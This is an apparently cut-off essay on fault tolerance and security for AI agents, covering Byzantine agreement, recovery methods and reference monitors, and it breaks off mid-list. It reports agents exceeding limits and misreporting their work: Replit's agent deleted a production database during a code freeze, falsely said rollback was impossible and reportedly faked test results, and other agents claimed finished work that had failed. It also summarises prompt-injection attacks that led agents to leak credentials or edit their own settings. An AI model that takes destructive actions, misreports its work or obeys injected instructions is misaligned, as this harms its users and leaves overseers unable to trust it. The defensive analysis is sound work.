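In 1980 Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors can't tolerate one fault. Engineers had generally assumed they could. Two years later the three researchers retold the problem as a story about generals, because Lamport had noticed how much attention a story about dining philosophers had brought to another problem. A former Boeing employee later told Lamport that the company's passenger-plane designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that its military and space-station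 teams still didn't understand it in the early 1990s.

### Why three participants are too few

In the story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The method must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** all loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- **Validity:** if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

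Now let a coordinating program at the bicycle shop tell agents A and B whether to write new orders to the old database or the new one. A receives "new" from the coordinator, and B tells A that it received "old". There are two possible explanations:

1. The coordinator is honest and sent "new" to both, and B is lying. Validity requires A to use the new database.
2. The coordinator is faulty and sent "new" to A and "old" to B, and B is reporting honestly.

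A receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way and use the new database. By the same argument with the roles reversed, B must use the old one whenever the coordinator tells it "old". So in the second case, two honest agents write to different databases, which violates agreement. More messages don't help, because the faulty participant can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal reasoning of this kind, since people have used equally plausible arguments to "prove" false results, but the 1980 paper contains a rigorous proof.

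Adding a third agent solves the problem. Each agent sends the other two the value it received from the coordinator, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one agent sends false values, each of the others still has two correct copies of the coordinator's value. If the coordinator is the faulty component, all three agents work correctly, so they all end up with the same three values and reach the same result.

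In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine participants requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total. Six can't withstand two traitors, for example. If they could, three participants could each play two of the six roles, and a single traitor among the three would control only two roles. The three would then withstand one traitor, which is impossible. With seven participants and two traitors, the original method needs three rounds of messages, with 6·5·4 = 120 messages in the last round alone. Later protocols are much more efficient. A file service built on PBFT, a protocol from 1999, ran only 3 percent slower than an ordinary service with no copies.

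The bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered, and that the receiver knows who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. It also assumes that honest participants follow the method exactly, which is a reason to put the exchange in ordinary code and let the language model supply only its own value. If participants can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, B can no longer misquote the coordinator, and the generals' problem becomes solvable with any number of traitors. A majority vote on results still needs 2*f* + 1 copies, because a signature shows which agent sent a message but the message may still be wrong.

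### Agreement and validity without truth

Neither condition requires the decision to be right. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from getting a bad plan adopted, but did not try to define a bad plan. They point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, in which case their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same values.

The shop's dashboard shows "copy complete" even when the last hour of orders is missing. Four agents rely on it to decide whether to delete the old database. Three are honest and report "complete". The fourth is faulty and tells some of its peers "complete" and others "incomplete". The protocol works correctly. The honest agents all settle on the same four reports, and the majority is "complete", which is what every honest agent reported. They then delete the old database, including the orders that were never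 copied.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent that needs disk space finds a folder of backups named "active", takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress, and proposes deleting its contents. The folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. A classical agreement protocol would carry out the deletion on every machine.

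### Seven agents, six of them "malicious"

Recent experiments seem at first to exceed the theorem's limit of two faulty participants out of seven. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven language-model agents in networks such as a chain, a star and a complete graph. With six of the seven agents labelled malicious, the group still gave the right final answer to 70 to 90 percent of school mathematics problems, depending on the network.

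The malicious agents, however, were a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answering the same prompts as the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Before any discussion, 63 to 71 percent of the individual mathematics answers were correct, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time even if the strong agent was always right. The weak model did much worse on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. On these, the group's accuracy ranged from 10 percent with a weak agent at the centre of a star network to 90 percent with the strong agent there. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because the two models differed on them.

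The theorem covers the worst possible behaviour, so better results against milder misbehaviour wouldn't refute it either. It also assumes that participants have only one another's messages to go by. An agent can check a mathematics answer by working it out, and so could in principle ignore six wrong neighbours, but it can't work out which database the coordinator named to B.

Zheng and colleagues then built a protocol that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour more confident than itself, and the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, a small classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal signals. With this version, the group answered every question correctly in every network. In another version, the agents state their own confidence.

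In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) attacked the protocol with bad agents that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. Working alone, GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem in a set from a mathematics competition. After four good agents running that model discussed the problems with three bad agents, the majority of the good agents was right on only 10 percent of them.

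The remedy is to ignore what agents claim about themselves. In each round, an agent scores its neighbours' answers with its own model. Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards up to *F* of the worst, where *F* is the largest number of bad neighbours the designers expect any agent to have. It then revises its answer using the rest. The network also needs enough links for information to keep spreading after the discards. For any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group.

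With this method, the honest agents' majority answer was correct on 93.3 percent of the competition problems. That is far better than 10 percent but worse than the 100 percent each honest agent achieved alone, and the method takes 91 model calls per problem. The exchange is more useful when the honest agents differ in ability. In one test with small open models, accuracy rose from 43 to 60 percent for the weaker agents and from 68 to 71 percent for the stronger ones.

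The mathematical guarantee covers the scores an agent assigns, so its value depends on the agent's judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. They tested only one kind of attack, in which bad agents repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence. A wrong solution written to persuade the scoring model might do more damage.

### Votes on infrastructure changes

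He and Yu use agents to judge whether a proposed change to a company's servers is safe. The agent proposing the change submits it in a fixed format, with the evidence it relied on. A panel of two, four or seven other agents, depending on the risk, then votes. Panel members can't change anything themselves, come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Some can veto the change. A separate program carries it out only after checking the signed votes.

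The test used 500 invented scenarios, some of them modelled on public incidents. On the part held back for testing, the results were:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel with a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

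The last figure amounts to about 2 approvals in 600 trials. Comparing the two panels exaggerates the value of diversity, because the single-model panel used a compact model while the mixed panel could also use two leading ones. Roles also mattered a great deal, since panel members with generic instructions approved 14.8 percent of unsafe changes. When He and Yu simulated members whose errors coincided completely, the mixed panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4 percent. The scenarios came from templates and two authors checked the labels, so the rates may not carry over to a real company.

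### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail when every member does its assigned job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose a balance between them. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

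With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

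Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker for the news recommender. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

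Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chat helped only in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. The written requirements seem to have made the individual modules more cautious, while the coder responsible for safety restored the testing and fixing. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

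Agreement protocols don't address this kind of failure. The coders followed their instructions, and adding more participants would not have helped if nobody was assigned to test the whole program.

### When every agent reads the same document

Suppose someone has edited the shop's maintenance guide to describe the old database as a disposable copy. If one of four agents reads the guide and the other three rely on better information, the misled agent counts as one Byzantine fault, and the others can outvote it.

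If all four agents read the page, whether the theorem's guarantee applies depends on what "faulty" means. If an agent is faulty when it holds a false belief, all four are faulty and the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is faulty only when it departs from the protocol, none are, because each agent honestly reports what it read. The guarantee then holds in full, and the agents unanimously delete the database. The attacker doesn't need to send conflicting messages, which is the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

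He and Yu list this attack as a threat because panel members have to read the evidence, which may contain instructions. Their design limits how much any one compromised member can do and attaches a digital fingerprint of the evidence to every vote, to prove that all members judged the same record. If the record contains the attack, the fingerprint proves that they all received it. The simulated 8.4 percent isn't an upper limit for this case either, because a misleading document could make errors more frequent, whereas the simulation only made ordinary errors coincide.

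Extra sources are therefore more useful here than extra agents. The shop could compare the database with the payment provider's list and the confirmation e-mails sent to customers. If one of these three independent records is false, the other two can outvote it, which is impossible when four agents all read the same record.

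## Restarting, retrying and undoing

Filters, votes and agreement protocols all let some errors through, so engineers also plan how to recover. A *restart* stops a program and starts it again from a clean state. A *retry* repeats an action that failed. A *rollback* returns data to an earlier saved state. A *compensation* is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Restarts and retries don't undo anything, and a rollback can restore only data that the system itself holds.

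### Recovery blocks and transactions

Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, described an influential scheme in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975). A recovery block consists of a main routine, one or more alternatives and an acceptance test. It works as follows:

1. The system saves the old value of anything the main routine changes.
2. When the routine finishes, the acceptance test examines the result.
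3. If the result passes, the system discards the saved values and carries on.
4. If it fails, the system restores the saved values and runs the next alternative. When no alternatives remain, the block fails, and any larger block that contains it has to recover.

Randell's example of a recovery block sorts a list with up to three different programs, trying the next one if the result fails a test. The test checks that the items are in order and that their sum hasn't changed, which catches most lost or altered items with little computation. A Simplex system rejects a dangerous command before it takes effect, whereas a recovery block lets the routine run and then undoes any harmful changes. It therefore relies on the test to detect errors and on the saved values to reverse them.

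Randell also described a "domino effect" among programs that exchange messages. Suppose the bicycle shop's order program tells the warehouse program at 10:05 to ship a wheel, and later returns to its state at 10:00. The warehouse program now has an instruction for an order that no longer exists, so it has to return to an earlier state too, and so does any program it has sent a message to since.

Databases offer a similar feature, the transaction. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines it by three properties: atomicity (all or nothing), durability (the effects survive failures) and consistency (the change is correct). When a customer buys a saddle, the shop must record the order and reduce the stock. If the program crashes between the two, the database uses a log of changes to reverse the first. The database can enforce atomicity and durability by itself, but it can check correctness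 only against rules that somebody has written down. If an agent deletes the wrong table in a transaction, the deletion is complete and permanent.

### Why a second try usually works

Restarting a failed program often works, even though the fault that stopped it is still there. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of fault. Bohrbugs reappear every time the program repeats the operation. Heisenbugs depend on temporary conditions, such as a full disk or two operations that happen to overlap, and these have often passed by the time the program restarts. Testing removes most Bohrbugs because engineers can reproduce them, so the faults left in mature software are mostly Heisenbugs.

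Gray worked at Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. A Tandem process that detected an error in itself stopped at once, and a backup process repeated the operation. Error logs for one program, the print spooler, on several dozen systems showed 132 software faults, only one of which also stopped the backup. That result may be unusually good. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system whose recovery routines kept the system running 76 percent of the time.

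Fast recovery can be worth as much as rare failure. If *F* is the average time between failures and *R* the average time to recover, a system is available for a share

*F* / (*F* + *R*)

of the time. One that fails every two weeks and takes 90 minutes to recover is available 99.6 percent of the time. Cutting the recovery to one minute raises this to 99.995 percent without removing a single fault.

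In *Crash-Only Software* (2003), George Candea and Armando Fox proposed dropping the clean shutdown and making every start a recovery, since a program has to survive crashes anyway. This also keeps the recovery code in regular use. In one of their measurements, a Linux computer took 104 seconds to reboot cleanly and 75 seconds to reboot after a crash. The design requires programs to keep all lasting data in dedicated stores, so that killing a program at any moment loses nothing important.

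In Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, a supervisor process restarts any worker process that crashes. By default, if a second restart is needed within five seconds, the supervisor shuts down its workers and itself so that the supervisor above it can restart the whole group.

Restarts help least with mistakes in administration. After excluding new products with recurring problems, Gray attributed 42 percent of Tandem's reported system failures to administration, 25 percent to software and 18 percent to hardware. Administration meant operating, configuring and maintaining the system, which is the job the bicycle shop has given its agent. An administrator's wrong command isn't a Heisenbug, so a retry just carries it out again.

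### Running a sampled model again

Random sampling makes some of an agent's mistakes transient. Given the same prompt, the agent may choose the wrong server on one run and the right one on the next. An agent that fails one try in ten on every task, independently each time, fails three times in a row on only one task in 1,000. Retries, like votes, don't help with tasks the agent always fails.

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that weaker models fail consistently when they repeat a task, so switching to a stronger model is more worthwhile than retrying with a weaker one. Even a successful retry helps only if a person or program can tell that it succeeded. Repeatedly rewording a blocked command until a fallible check lets it through is also a form of retrying.

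A retry in the same conversation is not fully independent of the failed attempt, which is still in the prompt and which the model may build on. Starting a new conversation removes that influence but also removes the agent's record of what it has already done. Gray describes the same problem in Tandem's simplest backup processes, which took over with "amnesia" and left the database in a mess unless a transaction cleaned it up.

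Randomness also makes failures harder to investigate. If an engineer reruns an agent that deleted a table and the second run goes well, the fault may still be there. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. With one of the bugs, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

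The program that runs the model can log every model output and tool result. After a server crash, the program can feed the logged outputs and results back in, without running the commands again, to return the agent to the exact point it had reached. Replaying the log after a bad decision would reproduce that decision, so it is better to go back to a point before it and sample from the model again.

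### Failures that nobody notices

All of these methods start only after a person or system detects a failure. A common detector is the watchdog timer, which a working program has to keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart.

An agent can keep acting without making progress. Yu and colleagues counted a run as stuck if the agent made at least three identical tool calls in a row. Seven models each ran four tasks once, starting work without first reflecting on the ethics of the request, and 9 of these 28 runs got stuck. GPT-4o got stuck on all three ethically doubtful tasks but not on the harmless one, while three models never got stuck. The models ran without sampling, which may have encouraged repetition.

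Each of those calls would reset an ordinary watchdog, so a watchdog for agents has to check for progress instead. The program that executes tool calls could stop the agent after three identical calls with identical results. This rule would miss an agent that changes a word each time, and it would wrongly stop one that checks every minute whether a long copy has finished. Yu and colleagues propose a monitor that would detect loops, but they tested it only on recorded runs in which agents refused a request and then acted on it anyway.

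Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking the result. The best agents in Artificial Analysis' test scored 98 percent on 52 office tasks. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and even then usually reported the work as done. In July 2025 Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files, a case the engineer Vanlightly discusses. According to the user's analysis, a command to create a folder had failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it then moved overwrote the previous one. Listing the folder after the first command would have exposed the problem.

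A failure is even harder to notice when every command works. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model had no information about the case, but it filled in the form and, as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports, wrote "I may have information regarding this case."

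The website accepted the form without an error message or time-out, so there was nothing to retry. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the police did not know about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

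The spam label at the receiving end contained the damage, but if a detective had spent a week on the tip, that time could not have been recovered. The exercise lacked a barrier separating it from real forms, such as a program that lets the agent fill in a form but blocks the final submission.

### Repeating an action without repeating its effect

When a request times out, the sender can't tell whether it was carried out. If the agent asks the payment service for a refund and gets no answer, either the request or the reply may have been lost. Retrying is right if the request was lost, but it pays the customer twice if only the reply was lost.

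Retrying is safe if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the stock of saddles to 12" is idempotent, while "reduce the stock by one" isn't. Even the first can do harm if the retry comes late, because it would overwrite a stock count that reflects sales made in the meantime.

Engineers can make other actions idempotent by numbering them. Tandem's systems attached sequence numbers to messages, and a receiver that got the same number twice resent its earlier reply instead of repeating the work. Many payment services accept a similar number, called an idempotency key.

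Agents complicate this because they may not repeat themselves exactly. After a restart, the shop's agent may describe the same refund in different words and give it a new key, so the payment service would treat it as a new refund. It is safer for the ordinary program around the model to generate the key, for instance from the task and the order number. An agent with shell access could still send the request another way, without the key.

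### Why an e-mail cannot be rolled back

A rollback overwrites the current state with a saved copy, so it works only on things the system has a copy of and can overwrite. It can restore the shop's database, but it can't erase what a customer has read in an e-mail. *Paper Review of "A Transaction Model"* notes that Gray put things that can't be rolled back in a separate class, "real" resources, with cash from a bank machine as an example.

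The usual precaution is to hold back outside effects until the rest of the task has succeeded. For example, an agent that needs to send an e-mail writes it to a queue in the database, in the same transaction as its other changes. If the transaction fails, the database discards the e-mail along with those changes. If it succeeds, an ordinary program sends the e-mail.

If a program sends an e-mail and crashes before recording this, it will send the e-mail again after restarting. If it records the e-mail as sent but crashes before sending it, the e-mail never goes out. Neither order prevents both problems unless the receiver can recognise and discard duplicates.

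Holding everything back is impractical for tasks that take hours, because a transaction may lock the data it uses until it ends. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long task into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and writing a compensation Cᵢ for each step that might need one. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

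A saga gives up part of what a transaction guarantees, because other programs can see its intermediate states. Undoing a saga also doesn't restore the exact earlier state. Accountants likewise correct an error by adding a second entry and never erase the original, according to the study notes *The Transactions Concept*.

Sagas rely on every compensation eventually succeeding, so the system must usually be able to retry compensations safely. Somebody also has to write the compensations beforehand, which is difficult when an agent makes up its steps as it goes. A step with no compensation should come as late as possible.

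### A task that fails halfway

Suppose the owner asks the shop's agent to move the discount codes to a new table and announce a new code. The agent copies the old codes, adds the new one, e-mails it to 2,000 subscribers and drops the old table. Its time limit runs out before it connects the checkout to the new table, so every customer who enters a code gets an error.

| Response | Discount codes | E-mail |
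|---|---|---|
| Restart the agent with the same request and no memory | the agent finds no old table and has to guess what happened | subscribers may get a second e-mail, perhaps with a different code |
| Retry the last command, which dropped the table | an error, because the table is already gone; the checkout still fails | no change |
| Roll the whole database back to before the task | the old codes work again, but orders placed since then are lost | subscribers have a code that the shop doesn't recognise |
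| Compensate | restore the old table from a backup and add the new code to it | the announcement is now true, so no correction is needed |
| Resume from a log of completed steps | connect the checkout to the new table, and all codes work | no second e-mail |

Resuming works best here, but only because nothing went wrong except the time-out. If the agent had copied the codes incorrectly before dropping the old table, finishing the task would make the mistake permanent.

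In PostgreSQL, dropping a table can be part of a transaction, so the table comes back if the transaction fails. In MySQL, the deletion takes effect immediately, so the owner needs a backup to recover the table.

A different order of steps would avoid most of the trouble. The agent could fill the new table, connect the checkout, place a test order and send the e-mail, then drop the old table a week later. A time-out at any point would then leave the shop with working codes.

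### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database during a code freeze while Jason Lemkin, an investor, was trying it out. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune describes the recovery as manual. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had also reportedly fabricated test results.

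Replit's head, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The missing safeguard was a separation between the development and production databases, which Replit then began to introduce automatically. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad said the company had backups. These would have been of little use to an owner who believed the agent and gave up, so the instructions for restoring data have to come from a source other than the agent.

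Replit's rollback reverses edits and database changes and returns the conversation with the AI to an earlier state, according to a description quoted by The Stack. Resetting the conversation removes the confusion that led to the mistake, but also any warning the owner has given the agent since then.

At PocketOS in April 2026, one deletion destroyed the production database and its backups. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course provider DataTalks.Club, reported a similar loss there in 2026, in which the automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Both companies had backups, but no copy beyond the reach of the agent's command. Gray recommended a remote copy with different hardware and different administrators, and estimated that it would protect against 75 percent of failures. For a company that uses an agent, "different administrators" has to mean that the agent has no permission to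 delete the copy.

Training has made destructive actions rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports a total failure rate in one test of 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 25.0 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where experimenters supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively in 18 to 25 percent of cases. An owner who gives such an agent thousands of tasks should expect to need a backup.

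### Limiting the damage before anyone reacts

Recovery takes time, so engineers also limit how much can go wrong before it begins. A software circuit breaker, a pattern Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), counts failed calls to a service. After a set number of failures it "opens" and immediately rejects further calls, which can end a retry storm. After a pause it lets a trial call through, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes.

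The shop could also put a breaker on its agent that blocks further deletions once the agent has deleted 100 rows in an hour, until the owner has checked what was deleted. This limit doesn't depend on error messages, so it works even if every deletion succeeds. It wouldn't stop a single command that drops a whole table, which needs a separate rule.

A staged release gives a new version of a program to a small share of users first and extends it only if no problems appear. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent a faulty data file to Windows computers around the world at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many had to be repaired by hand because they no longer started, so the rollback couldn't reach them.

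Small stages limit damage better than they reveal it. Say the shop takes 400 orders a day and the agent installs a new checkout program that loses 1 order in 50. A full release loses about 8 orders on the first day. A release to 5 percent of customers handles 20 orders and loses 0.4 on average, but the probability that it loses at least one is only

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Two times out of three, the shop would find nothing on the first day, so it should run the stage longer before extending the change to more customers. Staging also works only when the effect can be divided. For example, the agent can show a new checkout to 5 percent of customers, but it can't drop a shared table for only 5 percent of them.

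### Undo as part of an agent's design

Some researchers have built recovery into the environment where an agent runs. *GoEX* (2024), by Shishir Patil and colleagues, proposes letting people judge an agent's action after seeing its result, which is often easier than judging a command in advance. The system pairs actions with ways to reverse them and, where no reversal exists, limits the possible damage by restricting permissions. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often the reversals work.

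*STRATUS* (2025), by Yinfang Chen and colleagues, applies transactions much like the shop's to agents that repair cloud services. The agent runs a limited number of commands, then checks the system's health against what it was before. If the system is worse, a separate agent undoes the commands in reverse order, and the first agent tries another repair. On two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair tasks as earlier agents. The undo keeps a failed repair from adding a second problem to the one the agent is trying to fix.

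Its guarantee that repairs won't leave the system worse off holds only if one agent changes the system at a time, every permitted command has a working undo, and the measure of health captures the damage. Customers who place orders during a repair by the shop's agent would break the first condition. Restoring the stock figures to their earlier values would then also erase the effect of those sales.

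## Checking every action from outside the program

No recovery method can take back an e-mail that a customer has read. Security engineers therefore try to block forbidden actions before they happen, using a check that the program taking the action can't influence.

### The Anderson report

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and many of them needed to write their own programs for it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found that commercial systems gave some protection against accidents but almost none against a user who deliberately attacked the controls. An operating system, the program that manages a computer's memory, files and devices, had 100,000 instructions or more, too many for anyone to check them all. Much of that code had unlimited access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could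 expose everything.

Anderson's remedy was to put the security decisions into one small mechanism, the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. It also checks the kind of use, because a user may have the right to read a file but not to change it. Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that do this:

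1. Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
2. The system invokes it every time, even for the operating system's own actions.
3. It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct.

If all three hold, the rest of the software can't access anything the user isn't allowed to, even if it is full of bugs or contains a backdoor planted by an attacker. The guarantee doesn't cover what a program does with access it legitimately has, which is a serious limitation for an agent with broad permissions.

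The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Here it includes the monitor, the policy it applies and the hardware underneath. Anderson's second condition is now known as complete mediation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) stress in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that it requires a check at every access, not just the first. Suppose that at noon the owner of the bicycle shop withdraws the agent's right to read the customer table. If the database checks rights only when a program connects, an agent that connected in the morning can keep reading all afternoon.

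Mediation can also start too late. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its coding agent Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could place a command in those settings, and it would run before the user answered.

### The model as an untrusted component

An operating system assumes that any user's program may misbehave. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, want engineers to assume the same of the model inside an agent. Their argument has five steps:

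1. Attackers can write some of what an agent reads, such as web pages, documents and the output of tools.
2. The model receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, so text from an attacker can change what it does.
3. Training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Attackers repeatedly got past the defences of image-recognition models, and they have done the same with language models.
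4. The model can act only through other software, and that software can refuse a request regardless of why the model made it.
5. Rules that must always hold therefore belong in the surrounding software, and the model should not be part of the trusted computing base.

The third step is the most disputable, because it infers from past failures that future defences will fail too. Christodorescu and colleagues themselves present it as a conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. They object to relying on more robust models alone, not to building them. Their paper also doesn't cover models that misbehave without an attacker. A check on actions would apply to those as well, since it would block a database deletion whether the model was attacked, made a mistake or did more than it was asked to do.

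As evidence, they classify eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles each one violated. Most attacks violated more than one:

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: secrets must not reach untrusted places | 11 | Claude Code read secret keys from a file and leaked them through `ping`, a network command that needed no approval |
| Least privilege: a component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 | The coding agent Devin used a testing tool to put its entire file system on the internet |
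| Complete mediation | 3 | DeepSeek's chat service decoded a script hidden in an uploaded file, and the script stole the user's login token |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | The coding agent Amp edited its own settings to let an attacker's commands run automatically |
| Allowance for human weaknesses | 2 | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a command into a terminal, a trick that criminals first used on people |

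The numbers don't show how common each weakness is. Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, had published ten of the eleven attacks, so the sample largely reflects what one researcher looked for. The text also lists violations for two attacks that the table omits. Christodorescu and colleagues explain how the principles could have prevented the attacks, but they didn't rebuild the systems to test this.

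### The case for more robust models

Others hold that a sufficiently robust model with learned guards would make outside enforcement unnecessary. They object that such enforcement requires engineers to redesign their systems, slows agents down and makes them less useful.

Results from recent models strengthen this case. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, a classifier (here a language model) judges each action before the agent takes it, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 5.83 percent with a similar reviewer on and 19.03 percent with full access.

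Anthropic commissioned the test. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer models never faced an attacker who had adapted to them. On another benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would rule out a success rate above about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence, but ten repeats of the same scenario aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker.

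Christodorescu and colleagues reply that nobody can define complete robustness, because the model would have to judge perfectly what its user meant. They also expect many of the inputs that fool the agent to fool a guard model too, which is again the problem of correlated errors. Their argument that language models are not deterministic is less convincing, because a deterministic model can still make the same mistake every time.

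In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but it included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Claude's defences compare actions with the user's wishes, and here the user had entered the request. A network rule against sending data to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft regardless of how the model judged the user's intent. Anthropic, whose models did best in the injection test, writes that protection in the model will never be fully effective and can't stand alone.

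### Rules about meaning, checks on commands

A monitor outside the model has a different weakness. The bicycle shop's owner wants the agent never to do anything "harmful" or send out anything "sensitive", but the monitor receives only shell commands, file operations and web requests. Security engineers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

Suppose the shop's agent asks the cloud provider to delete disk 17. The request looks the same whether the disk is empty and no longer needed or holds the only copy of the orders. A command to run a clean-up script is even less informative, because its effect depends on the script's contents, which the agent may have edited a minute earlier.

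*ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the operating system. In one of its examples, the operating system refuses any attempt by an agent to delete a file in a certain data folder. The rule covers only deletion, so blocking the agent from emptying a file would need another rule. If the folder is on a rented disk, the agent could also ask the cloud provider to delete the whole disk, and the operating system would register only an outgoing web request.

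A monitor that compares only resource names can miss conflicts between different resources. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) gives the example of one agent updating a virtual server while another resizes a disk attached to it. The two requests name different resources, so the monitor can detect the conflict only if it tracks which disks belong to which server and what is happening to them. Some conflicts are only in the meaning of the data. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) mentions two agents that record opposite forecasts, "increasing" and "decreasing", which a database will store without an error.

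A network filter has the same problem. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request carries the session's own key. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything the agent can do at that address.

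### Enforcing rules on web requests

The gap is particularly wide for agents that use a web browser by clicking and typing. The same click might open an e-mail or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that blocking an agent's command for visiting a particular site didn't keep the agent off the site, because it could still get there by clicking on a search result.

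Their solution uses the fact that a click changes something on a website only if the browser sends the site a request. These requests have fairly stable meanings, such as "place order" or "add a login key". The system works in three steps:

1. The website publishes a list of its security-relevant requests and what each one means.
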